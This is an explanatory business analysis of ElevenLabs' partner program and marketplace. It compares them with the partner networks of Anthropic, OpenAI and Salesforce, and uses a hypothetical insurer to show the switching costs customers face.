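Until there is such a promise, sellers would be wise to build things ElevenLabs is unlikely to want to copy. Unlike a tool that summarizes calls and emails the result, the repair estimator is fairly safe because its maker has to keep up with the prices of parts and labour for thousands of car models.

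### Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce

ElevenLabs is also competing for partners' attention with much larger companies. OpenAI (2026) said in June, when it introduced its partner network, that the main limit on the value businesses get from AI was now the difficulty of choosing the right uses, connecting AI to existing systems and getting people to work differently, rather than what models can do. Constellation Research's *New tech, same enterprise playbook* (2026) had already mocked the AI companies for copying older software firms, whose products also needed consultants to install them.

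| | ElevenLabs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the program | No published figure | $100 million | $150 million |
| Member companies | Public directory, no published total | About 42,000 registered | No published total |
| Training | Certification through Partner Academy | 85,000 certifications | Goal of 300,000 certified consultants |
| Tiers | None listed | Top tier requires 1,000 certified staff | Three |

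The figures for Anthropic's members and certifications come from CRN's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, and those for OpenAI from CRN's *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners*. When Anthropic had certified more than 50,000 consultants, they worked for about 1,700 organisations, according to Channel Partners Conference & Expo's *Anthropic Points to Partner Progress for Claude*. Even allowing for growth since then, most of Anthropic's 42,000 member companies have probably done little more than register.

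ElevenLabs can't match that spending, but it may give small partners more attention. The top tier described in Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026) requires about 1,000 certified people, far more than a 40-person consultancy has. OpenAI, however, says it wants specialist firms of 100 to 150 people as well as very large ones.

These programs aren't always direct rivals. A claims agent can use ElevenLabs' voices and Anthropic's language model, so a consultant trained on both is more useful than one who knows only ElevenLabs. As Dina points out, ElevenLabs pays to use models from companies it competes with. It competes more directly with OpenAI, which also sells models for live voice conversations. A consultancy that already has hundreds of people trained on OpenAI's products could decide that OpenAI's voices are good enough.

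ElevenLabs' best-known partners already work with these companies. Deloitte has a long-standing Salesforce practice and, according to TechInformed, expanded its alliance with Anthropic in October 2025. Slalom also works with Salesforce, and BCG works with OpenAI.

Salesforce is the more useful comparison for the Marketplace. It opened its AppExchange store in 2005 and added AgentExchange, a store for AI agent components, in March 2025 with more than 200 partners. When sellers joined, Salesforce's customers already kept their most important records there. ElevenLabs' customers don't rely on it to keep their data to a comparable degree, though Memory would increase that reliance.

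Salesforce also invested in ElevenLabs, joining its latest funding round in May, according to Sacra. So when the insurer chooses ElevenLabs over Salesforce's own agents, Salesforce loses that sale but keeps the database contract and its small stake in ElevenLabs.

### What makes it hard to leave

Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs' Mati Staniszewski* presents the company's integrations and complete set of tools as a source of switching costs, meaning the money and trouble it takes to change suppliers. Sequoia, an investor in ElevenLabs, counts these costs as a strength, but customers have reason to consider them alongside the price.

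Suppose a competitor offers the insurer the same service for 20% less, saving $40,000 a year. If the insurer has to redo half of its $180,000 installation, switching pays for itself in a little over two years. If it also has to replace customer records in Memory, tuned models and automated Routines, bringing the full cost to $180,000, switching takes four and a half years to pay for itself, and few managers would bother. Before using these features, the insurer should ask whether it can export the records and whether it may keep a tuned open-source model if it leaves. It almost certainly couldn't take a tuned ElevenLabs voice model to a competitor.

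Developers who use only the speech models can leave ElevenLabs most easily. Many already combine suppliers based on speed and cost, and Sacra estimates that ElevenLabs charges about five times as much per minute as its competitor Cartesia. ElevenAgents saves developers the work of connecting the parts of a voice agent, but leaves them less free to replace one part with a cheaper one.

Consultancies gain a service to sell and a possible source of customers. Staff who moved to another platform would lose the value of their ElevenLabs certificates, though knowing when an agent should transfer an upset caller is useful anywhere. The Rotterdam firm earns monthly support income from the insurer, which gives it a reason to keep the insurer on ElevenAgents. But it could charge for a whole new installation if the insurer left, so ElevenLabs can't rely on the firm much to protect its business.

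Technology companies get good voices without having to develop them. IBM has promised clients the "flexibility to choose the models and tools" they want, so it could add a second voice supplier to watsonx Orchestrate, and most of its clients would barely notice.

Voice owners could gain from the Partner Program, because every new agent that uses a licensed voice produces paid minutes. But they have the least bargaining power. ElevenLabs' *Free AI Voice Generator & Voice Agents Platform* advertises more than 17,500 voices, so a customer who loses one can quickly find another, while a narrator who chose a two-year notice period must wait two years to withdraw.
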